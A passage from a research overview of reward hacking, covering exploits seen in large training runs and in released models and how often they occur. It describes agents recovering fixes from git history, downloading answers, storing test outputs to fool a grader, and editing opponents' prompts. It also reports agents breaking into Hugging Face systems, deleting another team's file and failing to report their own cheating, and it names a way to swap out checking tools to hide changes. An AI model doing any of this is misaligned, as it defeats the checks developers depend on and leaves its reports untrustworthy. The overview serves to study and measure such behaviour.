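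If easy exploits train a model to look for harder ones, developers should close the easy loopholes first. If easy exploits instead keep the model from sampling harder ones, closing those loopholes could make the harder exploits appear sooner. EleutherAI planned to use its library to test how much removing the easy exploits suppresses the others, but its reinforcement learning runs produced too little exploiting. Beigi and colleagues closed some loopholes, but only after the model had learned to exploit the grader, so any help from the easier exploits had already taken effect. A direct test would close the easy loopholes from the first training step in some runs, leave them open in others, and compare when the harder exploits appear.

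## Exploits observed in large training runs and released models

Developers of large models collect training environments from many sources, and they often learn of a loophole only when the model uses it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) recorded such discoveries while training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. Copies of the model worked together on each task, with a lead agent that could hire up to eight specialists. Every one to three days, the team searched tens of thousands of rollouts for signs of exploits, such as downloads from code-hosting sites or clusters of rollouts with identical scores. It also reconstructed the three best results in each environment and checked what they did. The team made 305 repairs in 114 environments, including fixes for broken tasks and crashes.

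| Loophole | Environments repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment showed the agent part of the answer | 60 | Feedback on failed programs named every hidden test |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 | An interpreter printed "error" for every program |
| The agent could hand the work to an existing tool | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust started one written in Python |
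| The agent could recover the solution | 14 | The project's history still contained the real fix |
| The agent could store known outputs | 2 | A compiler looked up the results of test programs |

These counts show how common each flaw was, not how often agents exploited it. Some of the exploits required almost no deliberate choice. The interpreter that printed "error" every time earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 rollouts ended with exactly that result. An unfinished interpreter that rejected everything would have scored the same, so an agent could have found this exploit by accident, as EleutherAI's model seems to have found its first exploits.

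### Recovering an existing fix

The most common exploit across these studies is finding the answer instead of working it out. Developers usually build a coding task by taking a public project, rewinding it to just before a bug was fixed, and asking the model for the fix. Hidden tests then check the result. If the rewound copy still contains the later history, the model can use the version-control program git to see the real fix. In one collection that Zarov and colleagues used, one git command revealed the planted bug and a second removed it. In another collection, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished code on the project's main branch.

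*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same exploit in Qwen models with 27 billion parameters during training on a mixture of coding and office tasks. The models took fixes from git history and recovered deleted code from build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, they did this in 12.33 percent of all rollouts on a set of feature-development tasks, and in 42.84 percent of the rollouts that earned reward. These figures imply that a rollout with the exploit was about five times as likely to earn reward as one without it.

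Theory predicts that a model will learn such an exploit easily. It takes one or two commands that programmers also use for honest work, so the starting model is likely to try them. The acceptance rate should be close to 100 percent, because the hidden tests were written to accept that very fix. The commands also work on every task with the same leak.

The model could also earn little reward from honest work. When Zhang and colleagues screened the feature-development tasks with a similar Qwen model, about 83 percent of the tasks had no success in eight rollouts. Their training method compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other seven, so a lone success gets an advantage of 1, while a success gets about 0.57 when half of the group succeeds. A recovered fix is therefore reinforced most strongly on the tasks that the model cannot solve honestly.

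Large runs also give rare exploits more chances to appear. In the last seven steps of Avalon-M1's training, the model produced about 101,000 rollouts, or roughly 14,400 per step, compared with 256 per step in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. An exploit that a model tries once in 100,000 rollouts would appear about once every seven steps instead of once every 390. The difference shrinks if the exploit works in only a few of the 147 environments.

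This evidence doesn't prove that training taught the models to recover fixes. A rate measured partway through a run includes whatever the starting model already did, and Qwen may have searched project histories before this training began. Measuring what training added would require sampling the starting model on the same tasks with the same leaks.

### What happened after a repair

Zarov and colleagues found that when they blocked one exploit, agents often turned to another. After the team removed later history from the OpenSWE coding tasks, 24 of the 66 rollouts in one audit downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those rollouts averaged 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. In another collection, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores. Some tasks need software from the internet, so the team restricted which addresses the agents could reach instead of disconnecting them.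 Even a standard download service for Go language packages needed its own restrictions, because it also supplied later versions of the project under repair.

A second case involved much more work by the agent. The task was to write a C compiler, and the sandbox contained both the test programs and gcc, an existing compiler. To prevent agents from storing gcc's outputs, the environment also graded each submission on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent stored the outputs under a code computed from each program's structure, ignoring names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. Alterations that changed the structure, such as redundant parentheses, raised the table's failure rate from zero to 98.6 percent. Zarov and colleagues consider freshly generated test programs the only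 complete fix.

This exploit needed several coordinated steps, yet it appeared even though credit assignment in the run was very coarse. Every token from every agent in an organisation received the same advantage, in rollouts that could last more than five hours. However, a single agent's success does not show that training made the exploit more common.

Beigi and colleagues produced a similar displacement in a controlled experiment by blocking two of three exploits, but their model had to learn to use the remaining one more often. The move from git history to GitHub may have required no learning, since an agent can search the history, find nothing and try the network within a single rollout.

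Instructions alone can shift a model's choice in this way. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited all 1,518 rollouts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of rollouts. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. In four models, prompts against cheating increased it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that models sometimes refer to such instructions in their reasoning and then ignore them, so misunderstanding does not always explain the cheating.

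### Searching for answers that are not there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether released models look for a leaked fix when none is available. The 20 tasks came from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui removed all later history, blocked the network and gave the models read-only access. Nine models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline for the other eight.

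The searches had three levels. Models first looked for commits (saved versions of the project) made after the task's starting point. Some then examined git's internal storage for deleted commits, and some went on to search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run on a Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried all three, found nothing and returned to the task.

Models varied widely in how often they searched for answers. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for one in nine of the last ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code made only one flagged query in those ten, about installed packages, on a task to repair the build system. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged query in all 20 tasks was that same one, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Other flagged commands may also have been innocent, because the most serious category includes listing the software libraries on the machine.

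No model searched for an answer on two of the tasks, one requiring a corrected email address in a copyright notice and the other a missing file-type label. In general, more models searched on harder tasks. But Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, and the reward would also vary little on a task that every model failed.

Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that leaked answers. The training reports make this plausible, since those environments leaked and the exploit earned reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that models exploited more after training that included reinforcement learning. But Gui tested only finished models, and the reasoning of some suggests another source. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that benchmarks are often built from copies of a project that may still contain the fix. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed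 and tried to download it. A model could have learned both things in pretraining and decided to search for the fix by reasoning from them. This is close to what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

If reasoning drives the search, the number of steps should matter less. An incident in July 2026 fits that view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The goal was the same as with git history, but the route involved far more steps.

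### Which exploits finished models use

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of exploit in 12 released models. The models played text-based games and could browse a simulated file system, where the researchers had planted the loopholes. A program flagged each use. The rates below are the share of three-game sessions in which a model used the exploit at least once.

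| Exploit | Games | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a planted bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's prompt | 8 | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opening a hidden solution file | 13 | 12.7% | 0–56% |
| Editing the opponent's prompt | 8 | 3.8% | 0–31% |

The researchers did not train these models, so the rates show the models' inclination but not how they acquired it. The overall ranking is also unreliable because the games differed between types. The program checks what a model did, not why, so it may have flagged some bugs that models triggered by accident.

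Reading and editing the opponent's prompt are easier to compare because both were possible in the same eight two-player games. Reading takes one command, while editing also requires the model to write something that might influence the opponent. Six of the 12 models read more often than they edited. The other six did both equally often, and most of those never did either. GLM-5.1 read the prompt in 60 percent of sessions and edited it in 5.7 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did each about a third of the time and accounts for more than two thirds of the average editing rate. A model's rate for one exploit is a poor guide to its rate for another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but used the planted bug in 28 percent of sessions.

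In a separate experiment with five models, Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Exploiting increased with difficulty for most models and puzzles. In training, a model that behaved this way would sample exploits mostly on harder problems, where they are reinforced most strongly.

Models also tended to repeat an exploit after using it once. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often played several games before opening the solution file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Their parameters did not change between games, but they no longer had to search for the file after finding it once, which may be enough to explain the repetition.

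Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that one agent's exploit can lead others to cheat. In experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared record, where the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those who had seen an empty record. Many agents copied even cheats that were labeled as rejected by a reviewer.

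These results suggest that training agents in groups could make an exploit more common before any update reinforces it. In Avalon-M1, for example, agents shared a message board and could read each other's full working record, so one agent's discovery could spread to the whole organisation within a single rollout. Separate rollouts can influence each other only through training.

### How often current models exploit

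The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It covers 20 models as of December 2026 and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
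| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates of cheating were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. However, the test also counts actions other than exploiting a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was using.

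Earlier OpenAI models did much worse in other tests. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that the model exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it tested for this behaviour. The Decoder reported that the rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

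The tests that produced the 12.6 percent and roughly 1 percent figures used different tasks and definitions, so the fall between them does not measure progress. OpenAI made a closer comparison by running two models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. These changes could lower both the starting probability of exploits and their acceptance rate, but the combined result does not show which mattered more. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits the results.

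Measured rates also depend on how closely auditors read the logs. According to Kouremetis, earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. Kouremetis found it in 37.1 percent of successes under the ordinary prompt, but this newer audit covered different models, so closer reading is probably not the only reason for the gap.

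### Exploits missing from the record

Some exploits escape detection. Zarov and colleagues searched for known signs of exploits and examined only the best few results in each environment, so they could have missed an unfamiliar exploit with a middling score. Asking a model whether it cheated is not dependable either, because AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

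User reports have a different bias, because users can report only what they notice. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, an online collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 622 as destructive actions. Because of the reporting bias, these counts are weak evidence of how common each behaviour is.

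Developers may also influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Developers remove other exploits before a model has had much chance to learn them. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to distinguish valid from invalid cryptographic data. The team simulated an agent that guessed at random, which would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial honest solution. Once developers correct such a scoring rule, they cannot tell from later rollouts whether the model would have learned to guess.

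A deliberate search for flaws can show which loopholes were available, whether or not any model used them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs coding agents to look for flaws in benchmarks. According to Gui, the system found exploitable flaws in nearly all the benchmarks it examined. A developer who listed such flaws before training could compare the list with the exploits that later appeared.

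Zarov and colleagues identify one loophole that their agents seem not to have used. Some checks ran inside the sandbox, where an agent could have replaced several checking tools at once with versions that hid its changes. The team never saw this happen. If an audit of 100,000 rollouts would have caught every instance, the true rate was probably below about three in 100,000. At 14,400 rollouts per step, a rate just below that limit would still produce an attempt about every two or three steps.
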